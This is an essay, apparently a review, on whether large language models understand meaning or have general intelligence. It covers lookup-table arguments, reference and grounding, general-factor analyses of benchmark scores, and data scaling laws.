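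Nobody talking to this machine could tell within the hour that it wasn't a person, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it first. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ sensible 20-word sentences and that people exchange 100 sentences an hour. The list would then contain $10^{1500}$ hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. This didn't trouble him, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, and a counterexample only has to be possible to refute a definition.

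For actual machines the size matters a great deal. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long such a table could last. He takes English to carry about 5 bits a word, which at 200 words a minute comes to 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles 16.7 times a second, and each additional second needs a table about 100,000 times larger. If each conversation takes up at least one bit, a store of $V$ bits lasts

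$$t = \frac{\log_2 V}{16.7} \text{ seconds}.$$

A store the size of the universe, packed to an extreme theoretical density, would last 37 seconds. Signals also have to cross the store in time, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, a sphere with a radius of one mile would last 5.6 seconds.

By the same formula, Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of weights, about $10^{12}$ bits, could hold a table covering 2.4 seconds of conversation, or eight words. A model of that size that converses sensibly for much longer can't be using a table like Block's and has to compute its replies from something far more compact.

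A compact system can still lack understanding. Block suggested that a small set of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks", like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot ELIZA, might do as well as most people in a long test. This is close to the many-skills reading. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the lookup argument must concern an exhaustive table, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. The restriction makes sense because most people can agree that the exhaustive table understands nothing, but whether a set of tricks understands anything depends on the tricks.

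Block also denies intelligence to a computer that predicts a person's every reply by calculating the movements of all the particles in their body. This computer doesn't need a table that grows with the conversation. Many people would disagree with him here, since the calculation reproduces everything the person's brain does. His comparison to a toaster doesn't automatically apply to a system that works out its answers.

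### Extrapolation guided by the prompt

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose an account between parroting and human-like reasoning. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a language model answers 12, having picked up from the two examples that each answer is one more than the sum. They take this to refute the parrot view, because the most likely token after "8 + 3 =" is 11. But a model's probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so 12 may well be the most likely token here. The example therefore counts only against the view that models repeat familiar strings without regard to context.

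They argue that a model extends patterns from its training data and that the prompt determines which ones, an account they call context-directed extrapolation. In a model that has only been pretrained, examples in the prompt select the patterns. Later training on instructions lets a plain request do so too. If the prompt doesn't indicate a suitable pattern, the model produces whatever is generally likely and makes things up. As evidence, they cite experiments in which models continue sequences of random tokens. If token A came before token B earlier in the sequence, the model gives B when A appears again. Memorizing particular texts can't explain this ability, but it is weaker for tokens that were rare in pretraining.

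Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use a scale of mental processes from educational research. They place models at "understand", which covers explaining and classifying, but below "apply", which covers solving a new kind of problem without being given the relevant generalisation. The ability they deny models is called "apply" on this scale, but it is close to understanding as defined earlier. They also infer that model abilities are predictable and controllable, and won't grow without limit as training increases.

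"Extrapolation" is a loose term, since an engineer who designs an unusual bridge also extrapolates from training. The account differs from the general-understanding reading only if its proponents say in advance how far extrapolation can reach. They do propose a limit, which is that a model can't use a generalisation that neither its training data nor the prompt supplies. Testing this requires tasks where neither source supplies the generalisation needed, such as problems in languages invented for the purpose. The failures that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite come largely from GPT-4 and earlier models, though they report that similar problems persisted in the first reasoning models.

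### Meaning as a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus argument's premise that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out. People can think about a perpetual motion machine, which can't exist, or reason that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on the physical objects. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, as long as someone pays for it so that a letter gets delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to other concepts, as the concept of a stamp relates to those of payment, letter and delivery.

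Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach such relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Astronomers can similarly work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, because gravity produced them. This answers the point that a text collection contains no intents, since a cause missing from the data can still be recovered from its effects. They cite a text-only model whose internal representations of colour words reproduced much of the structure of colour space. In their view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks another part, what a coconut looks like. Similarly, people who didn't know that water is H₂O had only part of the meaning of "water".

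A weakness in their evidence is that much of it concerns similarity between words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally require more, including sensitivity to which claims follow from others. A model could represent "stamp" as similar to "letter" without grasping that an unstamped letter may not arrive.

The relations between words may also help identify what they refer to. In another thought experiment by Bender and Koller, a model reads English text and separately processes a huge collection of unlabelled photographs. It must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous because nothing in the training connects the words with the pictures.

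Experiments have since recovered part of the connection between words and what they refer to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes one in which Schnaus and colleagues matched words to groups of pictures using a vision model and a language model, without any captions. They looked for the pairing that best lined up the distances between words with the distances between pictures. If "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "truck" in the language model, pictures of cats should be nearer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of trucks in the vision model. The resulting classifier put 51.1 percent of images in the right category on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, where guessing would get 10 percent.

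Sorting pictures into ten categories that are known to match ten words is far easier than counting jumping dogs. The experiment does show that a system can match words to things without examples of the match, but it used pictures, so it doesn't show that text alone can teach what words refer to. A few examples help too, according to a study of early word learning that Ramidi and Scharp also survey. A simulated learner had to choose between two ways of pairing two new words with two new pictures. It chose correctly about 80 percent of the time when it already knew about 21 word-picture links, and about 90 percent of the time when it knew 83. So the octopus might be able to find the coconut if it came ashore with working eyes and a few labelled objects.

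### Reference at second hand

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) accepts that reference matters but argues that a speaker can refer to something without having had contact with it. In the paper's example, Luke has heard only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false. Luke still refers to Peano when he repeats the name, because its history of use leads back to Peano. If a language model is trained on the writings of Luke's community, its words might refer in the same way.

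*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a word's reference requires intending to use the word as others do, a condition it takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection and doubt that reference requires the kind of intentions models lack.

Even if they are right, this adds very little support to the claim that more training data gives language models a general understanding of the world. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. If a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts for the same reason, the model might still be unable to say whether coconuts float.

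### How much of the physical world gets into text

LeCun objects that text provides too little data for learning how the physical world behaves. In talks he has compared a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The child's optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which adds up to about 115 terabytes, nearly as much data as all the text collected to train DeepSeek-AI's larger V4 model.

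His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, learns mainly from images and video. Predicting every pixel of the next frame would waste effort on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. So one network turns a stretch of video into an abstract summary, and a second predicts the summary of a hidden or later stretch. If the second network also receives a robot's next action, it becomes a world model in the formal sense, and the robot can use it to compare plans.

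Bytes are a poor measure of how much information a learner receives, since one video frame is nearly the same as the next. LeCun replies that a network learning by prediction needs this redundancy. It is harder for him to account for people who can't see. Thorbecke, in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language*, mentions that Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, often comes up in AI debates as evidence that language is the best path to intelligent machines. Keller does show that a person can manage without the data the optic nerve carries. But she didn't learn from text alone, because she had touch and learned her first words with objects in her hands.

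Text may also reveal more about causes than its size suggests. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models learn by something like the method of difference, which compares cases that differ in only one respect. Across enough passages about dropped glasses, whether the floor is stone or carpet affects what comes next, while the colour of the glass doesn't. Pietsch adds that this reveals relationships in the world only if the text collection is suitable. A model in pretraining can't choose what to vary, as an experimenter can, and gets only the variations that somebody wrote down. LeCun's argument is strongest for things people rarely write down because everyone knows them, such as how a wet towel hangs over a chair.

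### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller limit their claim to training on form alone. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or with records of how people respond. They also accept that unit tests in Java code on GitHub, which pair inputs with expected outputs, give partial grounding to a learner that can interpret them.

Current models get much more than text alone. Some also train on images, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks scores a model's programs by what happens when they run. Human ratings of answers carry some information about what the person asking wanted. The octopus had none of these, so an argument about what it couldn't learn doesn't show that a model trained with them can't learn meaning.

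It is still unclear how much grounding is enough. Bender and Koller point out that Dutch children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and that infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard them from a person in the room but not from a screen. They conclude that language learning depends on interaction. But Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on pictures and text match human judgements better than models trained on text alone. Since television also combines language with pictures, this suggests that children are not a reliable guide to what helps a machine.

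### What an experiment could decide

Part of this dispute is over how to define "meaning". Bender and Koller define it as a link to something outside language, so findings about how a model's representations relate to one another can't show that the model has it. Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning mostly in those relations, so a model could have it without any link to actual coconuts. Whether reference requires an intention is also a question of definition, and measuring a model can't settle which definition to adopt.

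Bender and Koller also make the testable claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They consider translation software trained on separate collections of text in two languages, without matched sentences. If it became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. That may be true of translation, but the claim is testable only if its defenders name the test beforehand, rather than deciding after a model passes a test that it didn't require understanding.

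According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick, who studies language in people and machines, thinks researchers should examine whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Training experiments could test LeCun's claim more directly. Researchers could train one model on text and another on the same text plus video, then ask both, in writing, about everyday physics that people seldom describe. If LeCun is right, the model trained with video should do much better, and giving the other model more text shouldn't close the gap. If the gap is small or closes, then however meaning is defined, text contains more information about the physical world than he thinks.

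## Whether success on many tests shows one general ability

Most people who credit language models with general intelligence do so because of how much the models can do, not because of a theory about prediction or meaning. Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued on this basis in the journal Nature in February 2026 that current language models have general intelligence. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

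### The argument from breadth

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes and then attacks the commentary's definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. What counts as sufficient is judged against people, the clearest examples of general intelligence.

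In the university's account of the argument, Erika Johnson writes that a machine doesn't have to know everything or get everything right to meet this standard, because no person does. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or outperform people. Chen and colleagues answer the usual objections by comparing models with people too. They respond to the objection that language models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories. They respond to the objection that models have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it.

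Chen and colleagues look for evidence at three levels. The first is ordinary conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second is expert performance, which includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think current models reach the second level, and they don't require the third because few people reach it.

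The argument rests on consistency. People decide that a new colleague is generally intelligent by talking to them, looking at their qualifications and seeing how they handle the work, without inspecting their brain. Anyone who accepts that evidence for a person but rejects it for a machine with a similar record should give a reason.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, credits an earlier version of the claim to *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Others have tried to make the standard measurable. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that grade depth and breadth separately. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated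 adult. They classify the abilities this requires using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from people's test scores.

One reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The objection is reasonable, because many people take "AGI" to mean a machine that could do almost any job, which is far more than the commentary's standard requires of an individual.

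By that standard, the conclusion is hard to deny. But breadth and depth describe performance, and an unlimited version of Ned Block's lookup machine would have both. The commentary could therefore be right about general intelligence, as it defines the term, without settling whether models have abilities that carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Salvaggio thinks success on tests doesn't show that a model understands, because engineers build language models to produce the outward signs of thought, which makes it circular to use those signs as the test. A model that passes the bar exam behaves "as if it knows the law", he writes, but the exam can't support the further claim that it does know the law. This is a fair objection to the conversational level of evidence, since training rewards text that resembles what people write. It works less well at the expert level, because a model can't make a program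 run by making it look like a working program. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The difficulty at the expert level is knowing how far to generalise from the successes.

### What a test result says about a person, and about a model

The bar exam covers a tiny part of what a lawyer does, and examiners infer the rest. They can do this because candidates forget most of what they read and can't memorize thousands of past papers. The easiest way for them to pass is usually to learn some law, which also lets them advise clients. A language model has read far more than any candidate and may remember more of it. It may also pass by learning law, but we can't infer that from how people pass.

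Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people generalise from one answer to another. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants saw whether a person or a language model had answered a question correctly, then predicted whether the same person or model would get a related question right. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 of these predictions across 79 tasks. Participants predicted other people's answers well, but were much worse at predicting those of language models. For instance, someone who sees a model invert a matrix may assume that it can do simple arithmetic, which would be a safe assumption about a mathematics student.

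Because of these errors, smaller models did better than very large ones such as GPT-4 where people gave more weight to wrong answers. Rambachan explains that an improving model can mislead people into expecting it to do well on related questions when it doesn't. MIT adds that people may have had too little experience with language models and could get better at predicting them. But practice could help only if models' successes follow a pattern that people can learn, even if it differs from the human pattern. The models in the study are also several generations old.

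A more recent comparison, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, shows that people and some models struggled with different parts of a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens without rechecking boxes pointlessly. People found it hardest to remember which boxes they had opened. Models received the full history of moves, so they had nothing to remember, but some still did badly when they saw the boxes only in pictures. In one condition, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text added no new information. Switching between text and pictures made no significant difference to the eleven people who played.

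Tests designed for people can even rank models in the wrong order. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes how Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes. The answers were moderately reliable and correlated with one another much as theory predicts. But the models' ranking by questionnaire score didn't match their ranking by behaviour on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

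These findings give a reason other than prejudice against machines to treat the same score differently when it comes from a model rather than a person. Researchers interpret human scores using what they have learned from studying humans, so they have to work out separately what a model's score predicts. The findings don't show that models lack general ability.

### Rival descriptions of the same successes

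Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that people routinely make broader claims for benchmarks than the specific tasks in them support. A later review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues found that only 53 percent came with any evidence that they measure what they are meant to, and only 16 percent came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

Reynolds explains the gap with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for an emerald that is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same evidence supports equally well the claim that all emeralds are grue. The claims differ about emeralds first examined after the date, which would be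 green under the first claim and blue under the second. Finding more green emeralds before the date can't show which claim is right, because each one fits both.

Several reasonable descriptions of a language model's ability can fit the same test scores. Suppose a model does well on a test of legal reasoning in which each question includes the relevant documents. It may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions about a legal text it is given, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every score, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model would do if a lawyer asked for a memo that requires finding the current law. Adding more questions written by the same rules can't show which description is right.

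Reynolds argues that tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a lot in common, so passing all of them may not show a single general ability, even if that seems the simplest explanation. The tests may all be short, with fixed inputs and a familiar format, and the training data may overlap with all of them. A model whose success depends on those conditions would pass every test and fail outside them. Adding a fifth subject under the same conditions wouldn't reveal this dependence, so it is more useful to change a suspected condition, for example by making the task long or leaving out the documents.

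Simplicity deserves some weight here. Goodman's puzzle applies to every inference from experience, including the inference that a colleague who wrote ten good reports will write an eleventh, so it can't be a reason to reject all of them. People can make such inferences because they know which differences tend to matter, but they still know little about which differences matter for language models.

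Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares today's models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. It argues that current models, like ENIAC, are already general despite their flaws. The comparison is useful mainly because the two cases differ in how people can establish generality. Engineers could tell that ENIAC was general from the kinds of instruction it accepted, which included loops and conditions, without having to infer it from the jobs the machine had done. Nobody can yet tell from a language model's design whether it is general.

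Claims about how well a system works that are based on its design can also be wrong when nobody tests them. Companies advertised their AI legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools searched reliable databases. Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries.

### The general factor

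A list of successes only shows that a model does well on each test. Correlations between tests add something, because they show whether models that do well on one also do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests rise and fall together. He proposed that a single general ability, $g$, contributes to all of them. In the simplest version, person $i$'s score on test $k$ is

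$$x_{ik} = \lambda_k g_i + e_{ik},$$

where $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $e_{ik}$ covers everything particular to that test. If all scores and $g$ have a variance of 1, tests $k$ and $l$ correlate at $\lambda_k \lambda_l$. With $\lambda = 0.71$ for every test, each pair correlates at 0.5.

One common way to measure a general factor is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one person to the next. If $K$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, this component accounts for a share

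$$r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

of the total variance. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 give 55 percent. Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60 percent.

Researchers apply this to language models by treating each model as a person taking the tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did so in 2024 with 591 models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results from a public leaderboard of open models, and Krakauer used published scores for major models released between 2019 and 2025. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026. On it, 421 configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) had enough scores to include, but the main results come from the 96 with scores on all twelve tests.

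| Study | Sample | Share of the first factor | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | About 66% | – |
| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard | 72% of common variance | Mean correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for model size |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% | 77% after adjusting for release date |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | 74.5% of common variance | 59.6% after adjusting for release date |

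The shares aren't strictly comparable, because "common variance" excludes variance specific to a single test. But every study finds a large general factor, usually larger than the one found in people.

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work out new problems. As Krakauer recounts, Ilić and Gignac thought their factor resembled crystallised intelligence and found little evidence of fluid intelligence. They therefore proposed the term "artificial general achievement" rather than concluding that the models were generally intelligent. François Chollet, who designs puzzles for testing AI, had already argued that developers can produce skill in a model with enough training data.

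The samples also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. *AI Cartography*, which analyses more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard that Kearns used, points out that many entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. The structure that best fitted the correlations had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A structure in which benchmarks shared nothing fitted worse, but it predicted held-out answers almost as well, with an average error of 0.22 instead of 0.21. Given a model's results on one benchmark, its results on the others add little to predictions about that benchmark.

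### A general factor without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, answered Spearman in 1916 by showing that tests can correlate without any general ability. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, and a separate coin toss decides whether each model has each skill, so having one skill doesn't change a model's chance of having another. Each test draws on 500 of the skills, chosen at random, and a model's score is the number of those 500 that it has.

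Any two tests have about 250 skills in common. A coin toss has a variance of 1/4, so the variance of each test's scores is 500 × 1/4 = 125, and the covariance between two tests is 250 × 1/4 = 62.5. The correlation is therefore 62.5/125, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component explains 55 percent of the variance, which is in the middle of the human range.

The "general factor" in this example is just the number of skills a model has. That number correlates with each test at 0.71, as Spearman's $g$ did in the earlier example. No analysis of the correlations could distinguish the two cases.

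However, Thomson's model supports the many-skills reading less than it first appears to. Each of his skills contributes to half of all tests, so none is a narrow trick for a particular kind of question. A language model with such skills could do well on a new test that drew on them, which is much of what people want from generality. It matters a great deal what the shared skills are. Keeping track of cause and effect might raise scores across subjects, but being good at multiple-choice questions would also raise them in every subject that used the format.

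With coin tosses, most models would score within two or three percentage points of one another, because chance evens out over so many skills. Real models differ far more, mainly because some have had much more training than others. If the example included these differences in training, scores on different tests would correlate even if the tests shared no skills.

Suppose each test draws on 100 skills that no other test uses. More training gives a model more skills of every kind, but the effect on any single skill is weak, so two skills correlate at only $\rho = 0.1$ across models. A test adds up $m = 100$ of them. The particular luck of each skill then mostly cancels, while the effect of training accumulates, and two tests correlate at

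$$r = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{10.9} \approx 0.92.$$

The first principal component of scores on ten tests that have nothing in common then explains 93 percent of the variance. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

### Adjusting for size and date

In the last example, the correlations should vanish among models with the same amount of training, whereas some correlation should remain if tests share skills or depend on one ability.

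Kearns tested something close to this. He found that the dominant factor tracked model size, measured by the number of weights, and he subtracted from each score what size alone would predict. Zhu reports that the mean correlation then fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The drop is substantial, but the remaining correlation is well above zero and is about what Thomson's random halves would give.

Developers now seldom publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it lowers the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ranges from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. When Zhu counts each model only once, the share falls by 24.1 points. When Krakauer adjusts for date, the mean correlation falls only from 0.82 to 0.71.

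So the evidence doesn't fit well with the simplest many-skills account, in which the tests measure wholly separate skills and scores rise together only because of model size or release date. A defender could reply that size and date don't capture the amount of training. Two models of equal size may have been trained on very different amounts of text, and companies that release models in the same month don't have the same budgets. Developers also try to improve on all the popular benchmarks at once, which would make the scores rise together whether or not the abilities are related.

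The adjustment can also remove too much. If larger models score higher because they understand more, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts the understanding. Zhu makes a similar point about release date, since later models are better partly because of real progress. A drop after adjustment therefore doesn't count against a general ability that grows with training. Only a drop to nearly zero would strongly favour separate skills, and no study in the table found one.

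### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer thinks the general factor has begun to break up. He groups models by release date and analyses their scores on the same four tests in each period: general knowledge, school word problems, competition mathematics and short programming tasks. The first component accounts for 92 percent of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the next six months, and 64 percent among four from September 2024 on. By then some developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

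The fall to 64 percent is very weak evidence. With only four models, chance alone would give a first component of about 60 percent on average, even if scores on the four tests were completely unrelated. The figure therefore can't show how strong the factor was in that period, and Krakauer treats the result as descriptive.

A comparison that adds graduate-level science questions is somewhat more reliable. It has seven models in each of the two earlier periods, and the share falls from 92 to 77 percent between them. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising. The later models may also have been closer together in overall ability, which would make differences specific to each test a larger part of the variation in scores. Statistical checks didn't confirm a second factor in either period.

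Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores of all 19 models. The correlations between the remainders average −0.24, and he infers that models trade ability in one area for ability in another. But the subtraction itself produces much of this negative correlation. The five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one test then has to be below it on others. If the five remainders vary by similar amounts, their mean correlation must be about −0.25, whatever the tests measure.

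With the general factor removed, scores in competition mathematics still correlate with scores in graduate-level science, and scores on school word problems with scores in programming. This suggests some structure beyond the general factor, though 19 models are too few to say much about it.

### Predicting one test from others

If different tests draw on the same abilities, a model's answers to a few questions should predict its scores on many tests. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, gave 65 models nearly 110,000 questions from 163 tasks. For models not used to fit it, their statistical method chose questions one at a time, according to how informative each would be. After 16 questions, it could predict a model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. The main analysis leaves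 out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the result applies to them too.

This is better evidence of common structure than a high average score, because it shows that results on some parts of the tests help predict results on others. But the method relies on data showing how 55 other models did on the 112 tasks, and therefore how hard each question is. It predicts how a new model will compare with those models, which it can't do for a task that no model has attempted. Several separate skills that improve together with training would also make such predictions easy.

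Four of the tests on Zhu's leaderboard imitate paid work or tasks with software tools. A model's average on the other eleven tests accounts for 77 percent of the variation in its score on one of these four. Using three factors instead of one average raises this to 81 percent, so a single number loses some information, but the advantage disappears with a different family of prediction methods. The eleven tests include the other three work-like tests, so the result doesn't show how well academic scores alone would predict performance on this kind of test.

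Someone choosing a model for tasks like those on the leaderboard may not need to know whether its success on many tests comes from one general ability or many separate ones.

### What correlations leave out

A general factor describes differences between models rather than what each model can do, so factor analysis can miss the knowledge that models have most securely. Suppose every model on a leaderboard understood equally well how objects fall. They would all get full marks on questions about it, so there would be no differences to correlate, and the general factor would not reflect that understanding. Krakauer notes that a test becomes useless for this kind of analysis once the leading models get close to the maximum score.

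It can also find a factor that corresponds to nothing inside any individual model. In the example with 100 skills per test, the models differed in how much training their developers gave them, so examining the inside of a model wouldn't reveal a component that functions as $g$.

Language models' scores on unlike tests are correlated, which fits the view that the models have a general understanding of the world. Correlations near zero would have been a serious problem for that view. However, separate skills could also have produced the correlations we see.

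A training experiment could separate these possibilities more directly. Researchers could take two copies of one model, give one extra practice in mathematics, and compare the two on contract law. If the copy with extra practice does better on law, the two subjects share something that the model can learn from either. If it improves only in mathematics, a correlation of 0.8 between mathematics and law scores across the models on a leaderboard is no reason to expect progress in one subject to help with the other.

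## How abilities depend on the amount and content of training data

OpenAI's early models popularized the claim that more training data produces general understanding. The company titled its 2019 paper on GPT-2 *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, and a year later it applied much the same training to a far larger network, GPT-3. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) cites the result that the largest GPT-3 model added two-digit numbers correctly 76.9 percent of the time without an example in the prompt. Results like this suggested that a big enough network learns simple reasoning from text without anyone teaching it.

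### What more data does to the average loss

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, the average penalty from the training formula, falls in a regular way as the network grows. Developers responded mainly by building larger networks, and they trained most of the largest on about 300 billion tokens whatever the size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

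$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss per token, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

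Hoffmann and colleagues put $\beta$ at 0.28, so ten times more data multiplies the data term by $10^{-0.28}$, or 0.52, which nearly halves it. However, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the experimental data from a graph and found that the published values fitted it badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gives $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. With this $\beta$, ten times more data multiplies the data term by 0.43.

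For a model with 70 billion weights, like Chinchilla, the refitted data term falls from 0.075 to 0.032 as training data grows from 1.4 trillion to 14 trillion tokens. The total loss falls from 1.97 to 1.93, or about 2 percent. This means the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the actual next token rises from about 13.9 percent to 14.5 percent.

This is an average over all tokens, and very different changes can produce the same average. The fall of 0.043 could come from slightly better predictions everywhere, or entirely from one token in a hundred, if the probability the model gives the right token there rose from 1 percent to 72 percent. The formula doesn't show which tokens improved, or whether the improvement amounts to a new ability.

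Small differences in loss can go with large differences in test scores. Chinchilla took as much computing to train as an earlier model, Gopher, but it was a quarter of the size and learned from more than four times as much text. The refitted formula puts their losses only 0.026 apart, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher. This is good evidence that more text helps when computing is held fixed, but nobody could have calculated the gain in score from the difference in loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula also predicts loss less accurately the further a model's computing budget exceeds those of the models used to fit it.

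### How narrow skills can add up to a smooth curve

A smooth fall in loss might look like a steadily deepening grasp of the world. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show that a growing stock of separate skills could produce it too. They suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. If the most useful skill is number 1, then skill number $k$ helps with a share of predictions

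$$p_k \propto k^{-(s+1)},$$

where $s$ is a positive number. Under this power law a few skills are in constant use and most are rare. Training picks up the most useful skills first, because they reduce the penalty most. If each prediction depends on a single skill, a model with the first $n$ skills loses points only where it needs one of the others, and its loss above the minimum shrinks in proportion to $n^{-s}$.

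Take $s = 0.5$, and let a model grow from 1,000 skills to 10,000.

| | 1,000 skills | 10,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| How often a prediction uses the last skill learned | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Share of predictions that need a missing skill | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Loss above the minimum (first case = 1) | 1 | 0.32 |
| Training text required (first case = 1) | 1 | 32 |

Going from 1,000 skills to 10,000 takes 32 times as much text, because the 10,000th skill comes up 1/32 as often as the 1,000th, and Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs the same number of examples of each. The loss falls smoothly as the amount of text grows. But each of the 9,000 new skills works only on its own kind of case, and learning one doesn't help the network learn the next.

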